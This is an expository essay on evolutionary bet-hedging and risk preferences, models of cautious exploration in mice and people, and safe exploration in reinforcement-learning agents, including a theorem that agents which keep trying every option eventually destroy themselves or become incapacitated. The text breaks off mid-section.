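Lineages grow by multiplication, because each generation's offspring are the next generation's parents. A lineage that loses 90% of its members therefore has to grow tenfold to recover, whereas a forager's food adds up, so it can make up for a poor day the next day. A lineage's long-run growth depends on its geometric-mean fitness, which is the nth root of the product of its growth rates over n generations.

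Suppose good and bad years are equally common and affect every member of a lineage alike. On average, a bold animal leaves 3 descendants in a good year and 0.3 in a bad one, while a cautious animal leaves 1.2 and 1.0.

| Lineage | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Relative size after ten good and ten bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bold | 3 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
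| All cautious | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.095 | 6.2 |
| Half of each every year | 2.1 | 0.65 | 1.375 | 1.17 | 22 |

The bold lineage has the highest average yearly growth but shrinks over time. The mixed lineage does best, because its bold members multiply in good years and its cautious members limit the losses in bad ones.

In practice, good and bad years don't always occur in equal numbers. If 12 of the 20 years are good, the bold lineage grows 35-fold and overtakes the cautious one. The bold lineage has a 25% chance of being ahead after 20 years, but only a 10% chance after 100. Most bold lineages dwindle, but a few lucky ones become enormous, which keeps the average high.

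### Shared and individual risk

Now suppose that each bold animal has good or bad luck independently of the others. Each year, in a large lineage, about half of the bold animals leave 3 descendants and the other half leave 0.3. The lineage then grows by a factor of about 1.65 a year, or 22,000-fold in 20 years, while the cautious lineage grows only 6.7-fold.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that selection favours less aversion to individual risk than to risk that everyone shares. Selection can therefore favour a gamble that yields less whether the outcome is good or bad. Suppose one gamble yields 3 or 0.3 with equal probability and separate luck for each animal, and another yields 10% more in both cases, 3.3 or 0.33, but with the same luck for all. A lineage that takes the first gamble grows by 65% a year, compared with only 4% for the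 second.

Members of a lineage share a risk if the same drought, disease or mistake can strike them all, as one fault could strike many machines running the same policy. Many risks are partly shared. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, give an approximation that covers these cases:

geometric mean ≈ μ − ρσ² / (2μ)

Here μ is an individual's average number of offspring, σ² is the variance of that number, and ρ is the correlation between the success of two members of the lineage in the same year. If μ = 1.05 and σ² = 0.2, the lineage shrinks by about 5% a year when ρ = 1, stays about the same size when ρ = 0.5, and grows by 5% when ρ = 0. The approximation is poor when growth varies as much as it does in the bold lineage.

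The formula also shows why dividing eggs between nests may achieve little. Suppose a frog lays two eggs, and each nest has a separate 50% chance of flooding. Using two nests cuts her chance of losing both eggs from 50% to 25%, but one egg survives on average either way. A large lineage already has eggs in many nests, so it gains almost nothing from this extra security. If using a second nest even slightly reduced her average number of surviving offspring, selection would favour a single nest.

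Individual risk matters more in small populations, because they contain too few individuals for good and bad luck to cancel out. Starrfelt and Kokko describe a penalty of about σ²/N, where σ² is the variance in an individual's number of offspring and N is the population size. With N = 100, a gamble with a variance of 1 must average about 1.01 offspring to match one certain offspring. In the simulations in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026), evolution favoured safer strategies with lower extinction rates only when populations were small.

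### Seeds that wait for a better year

Cohen developed an early model of bet-hedging in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966). An annual plant's seeds can either germinate this year or stay dormant in the soil, where some of them die. If all the seeds germinate, one year without rain can end the lineage.

Suppose half of all years are good, a germinating seed produces 100 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year.

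| Share of seeds germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | 0.81 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 0.45 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 90.1 | 0.09 | 45.1 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

If all the seeds germinate, the average outcome is highest, but extinction is certain. Rees (1994) explains that when plants produce many seeds, the best share to germinate is roughly the probability of a good year, which is 50% here.

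Desert annuals provide the best field evidence. In a 22-year record of ten species, the species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year had lower average germination, as the model predicts. They also tended to be more sensitive to rainfall. Ten species is a small sample, though, and the species may differ in other ways that affect germination.

In simulations based on data from two species of desert evening primrose, keeping seeds dormant in the soil made growth less variable but also lowered it in an average year. The pattern was clearer in the annual species than in the perennial one. However, the simulations relied on only four years of data, including one exceptionally dry year.

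Dormancy protects a lineage against variable rain better than against a lasting shortage. Ortiz-Ross (2025), in *Weather the storm by spreading your investments*, describes how William Cuello and colleagues used 30 years of data on ten Sonoran Desert annuals to predict the effects of climate change. They predicted that all ten species would become less abundant, and that the fall in average rain would do more harm than the increase in its unpredictability. Adopting the best possible germination strategy would help the plants only slightly.

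### Two ways to hedge

Philippi and Seger (1989), in *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited*, describe bet-hedging as a trade-off between the mean and the variance of fitness. A standard example, which Starrfelt and Kokko also use, compares four types of plant in an environment where wet and dry years are equally common. The table shows how many seeds each type produces on average.

| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
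|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 100 | 58 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Wet-year specialist | 60 | 100 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| Generalist | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Mixture of 44% dry-year and 56% wet-year plants | 77.6 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 79.5 |

The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger, because every plant does fairly well in every year. The mixture is a diversified bet-hedger, because its plants still have good and bad years, but not all at the same time. Both lineages outgrow the wet-year specialist despite having lower averages, and the mixture does best. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two forms as ends of a continuum, since a lineage can reduce both the variation in each member's success and the correlation between members.

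To prove that a trait is bet-hedging, researchers have to show that it lowers average reproductive success, makes the lineage's success less variable between generations, and raises the geometric mean of that success. Cautious behaviour does not always meet these criteria. For example, a small bird that stores fat before a cold night is slower to escape predators, but Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, call this insurance because it raises the bird's own expected fitness. Similarly, Starrfelt and Kokko discuss frogs that spawned in several nests and had more surviving offspring on average, so bet-hedging is not needed to explain their behaviour.

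Variety among relatives does not by itself prove bet-hedging. Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, found large differences between individual fruit flies in their preferences for light and temperature. Their model, which used real weather data, suggested that the variety in temperature preference could be bet-hedging, but they did not observe lineages with different amounts of variety competing over many generations. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* found no link in annual killifish between how much development varied and how unpredictable the environment was.

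A higher geometric mean does not always make a lineage more likely to survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) found this in *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, where they simulated a version of the wet and dry example. Their populations started with 100 individuals and shrank by about a fifth per generation. A half-and-half mixture survived more often than the specialists for about 30 generations, but after about 40 the specialist with the highest average survived more often. The difference was so small that they needed a million simulations to detect it.

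A likely reason is that a shrinking population needs luck to survive, and variable growth gives it a better chance of a lucky run. The energy-budget rule similarly predicts that a starving bird should gamble. In another of their examples, dividing offspring between a risky habitat and a steady one did improve survival. The result therefore limits the use of geometric-mean fitness for populations close to extinction, but it does not refute the case for bet-hedging in growing ones.

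### From lineages to risk preferences

The same process might explain why people dislike risk. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population whose members maximise the expected logarithm of their payoff will almost certainly outgrow any population with different preferences. Maximising the expected logarithm of growth is the same as maximising its geometric mean.

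But this applies only to shared risk. For individual risk, the best rule is to maximise the average, as Heller and Nehama (2021) explain in their summary of earlier theory in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*. A person whose preferences followed both rules would value the bold animals' gamble at 0.95 if everyone shared the same luck and at 1.65 if her luck were independent of everyone else's.

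Heller and Nehama also show that a population grows fastest when its members differ in their aversion to shared risk. The least cautious members should take the bold gamble over any certain payoff below the gamble's arithmetic mean of 1.65, while the most cautious should refuse it for any certain payoff above its harmonic mean of 0.55. When the certain payoff is between these values, some members gamble and others do not, so the population hedges its bets.

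Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, apply the distinction to a puzzle in economics. People invest much less in shares than their attitudes to other risks would suggest. A stock market crash harms many people at once, so an evolved aversion to shared risk could make shares unattractive. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction because the model was built to explain a known puzzle.

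Other researchers think people may not distinguish the two kinds of risk. If a light appears on the left 70% of the time, always guessing left is right 70% of the time, while guessing left on 70% of trials, a habit called probability matching, is right only 58%. Yet matching resembles the best strategy for Cohen's seeds. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* argues that a population facing shared shocks needs this random variety to survive, whereas under individual risk everyone can safely make the same best choice.

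*To maximize or randomize?* suggests that people may apply preferences shaped by shared risk to individual gambles. This explanation requires people to sometimes treat shared and individual risks alike, whereas Robson and Orr's requires people to treat them differently. Without a way to predict when people will distinguish the two, the theory could explain almost any result.

### How often the choice comes up

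How often an animal makes a choice affects whether bet-hedging can shape that choice. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated populations of up to 5,000 individuals. A safe choice always yielded a payoff of 1.8, while a risky one yielded 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. An individual's total lifetime payoff determined how many offspring it had.

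If all risk-takers share the same luck each time, the geometric mean of the risky strategy, divided by the number of choices, is as follows.

| Choices before breeding | Risky strategy | Safe strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 1.80 |

With ten choices in a lifetime, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the simulated populations evolved to take the risky option almost every time. With only one choice, they evolved caution if luck was shared but risk-taking if it was individual. When luck was individual, the gene for taking risks spread even though about half of the population hardly reproduced.

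In a second version, hungry animals could benefit from gambling. Caution then evolved only if animals made just one or two choices and had very similar luck and energy levels. The researchers conclude that bet-hedging is unlikely to explain everyday foraging preferences but may affect rare decisions, such as when to migrate or how many eggs to lay. Bet-hedging is therefore a poor explanation for how monkeys choose between small amounts of juice hundreds of times a day.

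Diminishing returns are a simpler explanation for much everyday caution. Suppose an animal's expected number of offspring rises with the square root of the food it eats. A steady 10 units is worth 3.16, while an even chance of 4 or 16 units is worth 3.00. The animal does better on average by choosing the steady food, whatever happens to its relatives. If this were the only reason for caution, people should dislike individual and shared risks equally. Bet-hedging predicts that they dislike shared risks more. An experiment could test this by holding each person's odds constant and varying only whether everyone wins or loses together.

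Even that prediction has exceptions. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, found that shared variation in fertility at young ages can increase a population's growth. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes natural disasters that suddenly shrink a population from shared changes in birth and death rates, and shows that ordinary expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, can describe the best response to the changing rates. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, found that population size and the number of decisions in a lifetime also affect which strategy wins. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) argues that bet-hedging cannot explain caution about a one-time gamble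 with the same average payoff as the safe choice.

### Unknown odds as a shared risk

Ambiguity can create shared risk too. Suppose every member of a large lineage draws a ball and bets on red, and winners leave 2 offspring while losers leave 1. If the urn is half red, half of them win, and the lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. If they all use an urn that is equally likely to be 30% or 70% red in each generation, the lineage grows by a factor of either 1.3 or 1.7, with a geometric mean of 1.49. Selection would then slightly favour avoiding the urn with the unknown mix.

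But if half of the members bet on black, half of the lineage wins whatever the mix, and its growth returns to 1.5. Raiffa advised Ellsberg's player to hedge in the same way, by tossing a coin to choose a colour. Because she can choose either colour, bet-hedging does not explain well why she avoids the unknown urn.

Bet-hedging is a better explanation for caution about new foods. An animal can't gain anything by correctly betting that a food is poisonous. A food that poisons one member of a lineage would probably poison the others, but the lineage would survive if only some of them tried it.

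### Explorers that a lineage can afford to lose

Bet-hedging does not always favour caution, though. Suppose an animal that stays at home leaves 1.2 offspring, while an explorer has a 40% chance of dying before it breeds and leaves 3 offspring if it survives. Explorers therefore leave 1.8 offspring on average. If their deaths are independent, a large lineage of explorers grows by 80% per generation, compared with 20% for a lineage that stays at home, so selection favours exploration despite the risk of death.

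Now suppose the danger strikes in 40% of generations and kills every explorer when it does. A lineage made up entirely of explorers then has a 99.4% chance of dying out within ten generations. The lineage that grows fastest contains both explorers and non-explorers.

| Share that explores | Growth in a safe generation | Growth in a deadly generation | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
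| One third | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.30 |
| Half | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.27 |
| All | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The lineage grows fastest when one third of its members explore, even though all the explorers die in four generations out of ten. An evolved tendency to explore is therefore poor evidence that exploring is safe for the individual animal.

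## Models of caution: prior beliefs, risk objectives and avoidance systems

Evolution may favour caution, but a particular animal's caution could come from any of several mechanisms. A mouse that stays away from a new object may expect it to be dangerous, or may think danger is unlikely but give bad outcomes extra weight. Alternatively, a separate avoidance system may make the mouse withdraw, however much it could gain by approaching. The mouse's first response looks the same in each case, but later experience should change its behaviour in different ways.

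### Expecting danger

The distribution Beta(a, b) represents both an animal's best guess about an unknown hazard and its confidence in that guess. The animal acts as if it had already made a + b visits and met danger on a of them. It expects a hazard of a/(a + b), and each safe visit adds 1 to b.

| Safe visits | Hazard expected with Beta(1, 4) | Hazard expected with Beta(10, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
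| 10 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The two animals begin with the same expectation, but the more confident one needs 100 safe visits to become as optimistic as the other is after ten. Its slower learning may be reasonable if it has met many similar objects before.

An animal can also be pessimistic about its own future behaviour. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026), a review, describes a model in which the decision-maker gives some weight to the worst action it could take later. Suppose an animal that meets a predator can either escape and lose nothing or freeze and lose 10 units. If it gives freezing a weight of 30%, it values the encounter at −3, even if it would escape. This pessimism can make it avoid places far from any real threat.

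### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Suppose an approach yields +1 with a probability of 95% and −10 with a probability of 5%. The average is 0.45, so an animal that maximises its average reward should approach. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages only the worst cases. Harm accounts for half of the worst tenth, so the CVaR is

(0.05 × −10 + 0.05 × 1) / 0.10 = −4.5

An animal that maximised its average reward but expected a 50% hazard would also value the approach at −4.5. An observer who saw one of these two animals stay away could not tell which it was.

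CVaR averages outcomes over the worst fraction α of cases. In this example, that means dividing the probability of harm by α and capping the result at 100%. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it becomes a worst-case rule like the one for unknown odds. With α = 0.1, an animal should approach only if the probability of harm is below 0.9%, compared with 9.1% for an animal that maximises the average.

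CVaR is harder to apply to a series of choices. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which a first choice has a 90% chance of paying 2 and a 10% chance of leading to a second choice, where the chooser can take 0 or accept a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 2. At the start, with α = 0.1, planning to gamble looks better because the worst tenth of cases averages 0.7 instead of 0. But if she reaches the second choice and applies the same α again, the worst tenth of the gamble contains only the loss of 2, so she abandons her plan and takes the 0.

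A precommitted chooser avoids this inconsistency by adjusting α as events unfold. In the example, she raises it to 1 at the second choice, because reaching that point already put her in the worst tenth of her original prospects. A nested chooser keeps α fixed and applies CVaR at every step, so her plan takes her later caution into account.

Nesting can make remote dangers dominate a decision. In another example, three unlucky steps in a row, each with a 10% chance, lead to a loss of 5. The loss has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but at each step the unlucky outcome makes up the worst tenth of cases. The nested chooser therefore treats the loss as certain and accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid it. But nesting is not always more cautious. Mahajan and Seymour cite early results from the balloon task in which precommitted CVaR was more cautious within a single balloon.

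Gagne and Dayan also analysed the choices of 792 people in a game with two choices per round and drifting odds. A CVaR model described the choices of 40% of them better than a model based on averages, and many of these people had an α below 0.2. In simulations, players who disliked uncertainty could seem to have a habit of repeating choices even when they had none. The reverse can happen in the restless bandit, where habit can look like an aversion to uncertainty. People may have both the habit and the aversion, because the CVaR model fitted their choices better when it included a separate tendency to repeat them.

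### Weighing danger against curiosity

In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan combined beliefs about hazard with conditional value at risk (CVaR) to explain how 26 mice responded to a new object. Akiti and colleagues had filmed these mice approaching with their tails behind them.

In the model, a mouse starts at a "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. It can stay there or visit the object, either cautiously or confidently. A cautious visit provides less information, but the mouse is more likely to escape if a predator detects it. Each visit lasts two, three or four steps.

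The mouse expects the chance of detection to rise with each step, as if a predator were gradually noticing it, and to reset when it returns to the nest. This gives it a reason to make repeated short visits. If θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ are the dangers added at the second, third and fourth steps, the hazard at the fourth step is

1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)(1 − θ₄)

If the mouse estimates these dangers at 5%, 10% and 20%, the hazard is 5% at the second step, 14.5% at the third and 31.6% at the fourth. If safe two-step visits then lower θ₂ to 1%, longer visits also seem a little safer, because the hazard falls to 10.9% at the third step and 28.7% at the fourth.

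The mouse approaches because the object might be useful. Shen and Dayan represent this with an exploration bonus. The bonus shrinks while the mouse is at the object and grows back over time, because the mouse forgets what it learned or the object might have changed. On confident visits, the mouse collects more of the bonus per step but uses it up faster.

Finally, the mouse applies nested CVaR to its plans. A low α gives detection and death more weight, which favours short, cautious visits.

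### Why timid mice stop too soon

Shen and Dayan divided the mice into three groups. Twelve "brave" mice switched from cautious to confident visits and later spent less time at the object. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident, but their time at the object did not fall. Nine "timid" mice never became confident.

The model reproduced most of the differences in when the mice changed their behaviour, how long their visits lasted and how often they returned. In the fitted model, brave mice had a higher α and easily changed beliefs that long visits were fairly safe, while timid mice had a lower α and firmer beliefs that long visits were dangerous. All three groups expected a similar hazard at the second step, which is consistent with every mouse starting cautiously.

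A simplified example shows how a timid mouse can stop visiting an object before it learns that the object is safe. Suppose two mice both maximise their average reward. The first visit is worth 5 units, each later visit is worth 20% less than the one before, and being caught has a value of −10 units. One mouse starts with a Beta(1, 4) prior for the probability of being caught, and the other starts with a Beta(10, 40) prior.

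| Visit | Value of visiting | Expected cost with Beta(1, 4) | Expected cost with Beta(10, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.69 |

The mouse with the firmer belief stops after five visits, when it still expects an 18% hazard. The other makes nine visits and lowers its estimate to 7%. Each must then wait for the bonus to grow back before another visit is worthwhile.

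In the full model, timid mice also make only short visits, so they learn little about the danger of staying longer. Shen and Dayan predict that even these mice would eventually become confident, because every safe visit lowers the expected hazard. The experiment ended too soon to test this.

### What the mice could not reveal

Pessimistic beliefs and a low α were largely interchangeable in the fits. A timid mouse could be modelled as expecting a high hazard and weighting it moderately, or as expecting a lower hazard and weighting it more heavily.

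One likely reason is that the model had nine adjustable parameters, while Shen and Dayan summarised each mouse's behaviour with only four or five numbers. They also fitted the model to simulated mice whose true parameters they knew. The average estimates of the initial bonus and the rate at which it grew back were accurate, but those of α and several of the beliefs were not.

Differences in beliefs could fit the full range of behaviour even when every mouse had an α of 1, but differences in α alone could not. For example, some mice progressed to confident three-step visits but never made four-step ones. The model can explain this if those mice believe the fourth step is especially dangerous. Lowering α only delays the change to confident visits or, if α is low enough, prevents it.

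This does not prove that mice differ in their beliefs but not in their attitude to bad outcomes. The beliefs had six parameters, so they could take many more forms than α, the single number representing that attitude. Only the beliefs could make the model treat one length of visit as much more dangerous than another.

Another doubt is whether α measures a stable trait. The nine mice that already knew the object had lower expected hazards and a smaller exploration bonus than the brave mice that had never seen it, which makes sense given their earlier exposure. But they also had a higher α, and getting to know an object should not change a stable trait. The difference may have appeared because the model could not separate α from beliefs.

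### Learning a threat without planning

Akiti and colleagues explain the same mice's behavior with a model-free account, in which a mouse learns how threatening each place is without imagining what might happen there. The learned threat spreads from the object to nearby places through temporal-difference errors, which arise when the threat the mouse now expects differs from what it expected a moment earlier.

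Akiti and colleagues first modelled the object as a constant source of threat, which could explain growing avoidance but not why some mice eventually explored the object freely. They therefore treated the threat as an initial guess that safe experience could correct. Machine learning researchers call such a guess a shaping bonus, because it guides early behaviour without changing what the learner eventually believes. They suggest that dopamine in the tail of the striatum sets this initial guess.

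In this model-free account, the threat expected near the object can rise until the mouse stops approaching. In Shen and Dayan's model, the expected hazard only falls, and the mouse avoids the object because its curiosity falls faster.

Timid mice still returned occasionally, which is easier to explain if curiosity recovers. In the simplest model-free account, a mouse would stay away once the threat passed its limit. Mahajan and Seymour also argue that a single fixed pessimistic starting value cannot explain why animals repeatedly approach and retreat. They describe a proposal in which the animal's current belief about danger changes the influence of several learned values.

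However, Shen and Dayan could not compare the two models directly, because theirs also predicts the length and frequency of visits. They acknowledge that a mouse could produce the same behaviour by following a ready-made rule instead of planning. The brain might also combine the two processes, with dopamine setting the initial hazard that a planning system then uses.

### Avoidance that overrides a plan

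Pavlovian responses are reactions, such as withdrawal, that an animal makes to a signal of danger even when they don't help. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, modelled a fear system that learns only about punishment and pushes the animal to withdraw. A separate system learns which actions bring the best overall results. If ω is the weight of the fear system, the scores are

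approach = (1 − ω) × value of approaching

withdraw = (1 − ω) × value of withdrawing + ω × expected punishment

In the earlier example, approaching is worth 0.45 on average, and the expected punishment is 5% of 10, or 0.5. If withdrawing is worth 0, the animal withdraws when ω exceeds about 0.47. Fear changes its action even though the animal has no mistaken belief about the hazard and gives the loss no extra weight when valuing approach.

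In simulations, an agent that moved through a grid with painful squares suffered less pain when ω was 0.5 than when it had no fear system, but took longer to reach its goal. With ω at 0.9, it performed poorly on both measures. The best compromise was to let ω fall as outcomes became more predictable, which was almost as safe as a constant 0.5 and much faster.

Mahajan and colleagues then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a person touched a jellyfish or withdrew from it, and the wrong choice often led to a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the trials. The model that best described people's choices and reaction times reduced the influence of fear as uncertainty fell.

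The evidence is modest, because simpler comparisons of choices and reaction times found no significant effect. Outcomes also became more predictable during the experiment, never less, so a fear response that faded with time for another reason might fit the data just as well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment could produce similar behaviour in their simulations.

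Actions that prevent harm offer a clearer test. *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition* reports that the threat of electric shocks slowed people's responses specifically when they had to act to avoid a punishment. A reflex that suppresses action explains this better than prior beliefs or risk objectives do, because someone who expected more punishment, or gave it more weight, would have good reason to act quickly.

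Learning may change some innate responses. Akiti and colleagues suggest that an animal can be born with a high threat value for a predator's smell, which safe experience could then lower. In the simulations by Mahajan and colleagues, evolution instead supplies the withdrawal action, and the animal learns how strongly to fear each place. An entirely fixed action might continue even after the animal learned that the danger had gone.

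### When hesitation is the best plan

*Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations* (Bach, 2015) showed that waiting to approach a reward can be optimal if danger is high when the reward appears and then fades faster than the reward does. This could happen if food attracts a predator that soon loses interest.

Suppose food is worth 10 units and being caught costs L units. If the chances of finding the food and being caught both decline exponentially, the value of moving after t seconds might be

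10e^(−0.1t) − 0.4L × e^(−0.5t)

The best delay is 1.7 seconds if L is 10 and 3.5 seconds if L is 20. But if the chance of being caught stays at 40%, an animal that is going to approach should move immediately in both cases, since waiting only makes it more likely to miss the food.

Bach tested this in four computer experiments with 20 to 22 people each. Players left a safe place to collect tokens and could lose all they had collected if a predator woke up. The danger was constant over time, so they should have moved as soon as they decided to collect a token. Yet they waited longer when the predator was more likely to wake and when they had more tokens to lose.

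Players gained no information by waiting, and they could decide before the next token appeared whether to collect it. Bach suggests that they expected danger to fade, as it often does in nature. If so, their hesitation came from a mistaken belief about when danger was greatest.

In one experiment, bursts of static replaced the predator. Players waited an average of 501 milliseconds, compared with 576 with the predator, but still waited longer when they were more likely to lose their tokens or had more to lose. The delay therefore did not depend on a story about predators, although Bach could not rule out a built-in bias. In a follow-up, *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, people hesitated less when waiting increased the danger, which suggests that at least part of the delay depended on its consequences.

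### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Avoidance can persist for a long time even when no harm occurs. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. Their avoidance weakened over 324 trials without harm but was still strong at the end. They might have firmly believed that the cue was dangerous, given a lot of weight to a small remaining chance of harm, or been unable to suppress a fear response.

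Forced exposure to a safe object would show whether an animal keeps avoiding the object because it hasn't learned that the object is safe. Shen and Dayan predict that exposure would make timid mice confident sooner. But it would not distinguish a pessimistic belief from a low α, because mice with either would approach once they expected almost no hazard. If a mouse still withdrew after learning that the object was safe, a separate avoidance response would be more likely.

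A small, unavoidable hazard would provide a better test of α. Researchers could give animals long experience of an object that usually provides food but occasionally delivers an unpleasant puff of air. An animal that was only too pessimistic at first would learn the true odds and approach if the food was worth it, whereas one with a low α might learn the same odds and still stay away.

An experiment in which approach is the only way to prevent harm would distinguish a low α from an avoidance system. An animal with a low α gives harm extra weight, so it should approach readily, while one with a strong avoidance response should hesitate or withdraw.

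| Situation after long experience | Pessimistic belief | Low α | Separate avoidance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is completely safe | Approaches | Approaches, perhaps later | Approaches if the fear has faded, but withdraws if the response is fixed |
| Approach has a 5% chance of harm but is worthwhile on average | Approaches | Stays away | Stays away if fear has enough influence |
| Only approach prevents harm | Approaches | Approaches | Hesitates or withdraws |

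The second row's prediction for a low α assumes that the animal judges each visit separately. If it instead applied CVaR with α = 0.1 to its total from 200 visits like that in the earlier example, good and bad luck would largely cancel out. Even the worst tenth of totals would average about 27 units, so the animal should approach. Researchers would therefore need to vary the number of visits as well as the hazard.

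A single arena may also be too limited, because an animal can never be sure that a safe place will stay safe. In *Risking your Tail*, Shen and Dayan suggest changing animals' expectations through a sequence of environments. One group of mice could meet many harmless objects while another met some that delivered puffs of air, before both groups met the same new object. If the second group was more cautious, its experience would probably have changed its beliefs. The test with known odds could then show whether some mice in both groups also gave harm more weight than others.

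## Whether optimistic exploration can be safe in learning machines

Mice investigate strange objects and usually live to investigate more. A designer might therefore hope to build a learning machine that explores as optimistically as an animal and stays as safe. The argument has three steps:

1. People and animals choose as if uncertainty carried a bonus.
2. They mostly avoid disaster.
3. Optimistic exploration is therefore compatible with safety, so designers can use it in capable machines.

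The evidence for the first step comes mainly from games in which people lost only a few points or cents for a bad choice, and even there they sometimes avoided uncertainty. These games are weak evidence about what people do when an error could kill them. The second step is hard to check because most observations leave out explorers that died, and because a lineage can thrive even if many of its explorers die.

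If people and animals use an exploration bonus and still avoid disaster, their safety may come from other protections, such as neophobia, prepared fears, withdrawal reflexes and companions to learn from. Without one of these, the same bonus could be deadly. The argument shows at most that an explorer with a bonus may survive if something else deals with hazards.

### Why the usual guarantees need reversible mistakes

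Optimistic algorithms often come with a proof that their average shortfall per step, compared with the best policy (rule for choosing actions), approaches zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an algorithm can meet this guarantee while making any number of serious mistakes, as long as the average shrinks. Most such proofs also assume that no action has permanent effects, or that someone regularly resets the learner to a starting position.

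Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why some assumption is necessary. In this problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, but the learner can't tell which is which.

Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps. One of two unknown actions gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, while a known third action always gives 0.6. An optimistic agent treats both unknown actions as worth 1, so it tries one. If it can switch afterwards, it loses at most one point before finding the better action. If its first choice is permanent and either unknown action is equally likely to be the better one, it gets 500 points on average, compared with 600 from the known action.

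### A theorem about learners that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. An agent here is a program that chooses actions and learns from the results. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is, with probability 1. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because it only has to do as well as the trap allows.

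The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning the agent can never approach the maximum possible reward for the rest of its future. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent must eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself.

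The proof first shows that the agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose it tries a plan 50 times and then stops for good. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one so far but would give the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop after 50 attempts or any other number.

If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, the chance of survival is at most about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

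The theorem applies to any method of exploration that meets the standard, but not every agent with an uncertainty bonus does. An agent that eventually stops trying unpromising actions fails the standard, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the destruction could come long after anyone would have switched the machine off.

An agent that maximises its expected reward may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another may start giving a reward of 1 at an unknown time. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the familiar action. It may miss a permanent improvement, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploring can be fatal.

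### Optimism about reward, pessimism about hazard

One way to keep the benefits of optimism is to apply it only to reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, which designers might train in a simulator. Before each action, it adds up

cost so far + estimated future cost + penalty for uncertainty

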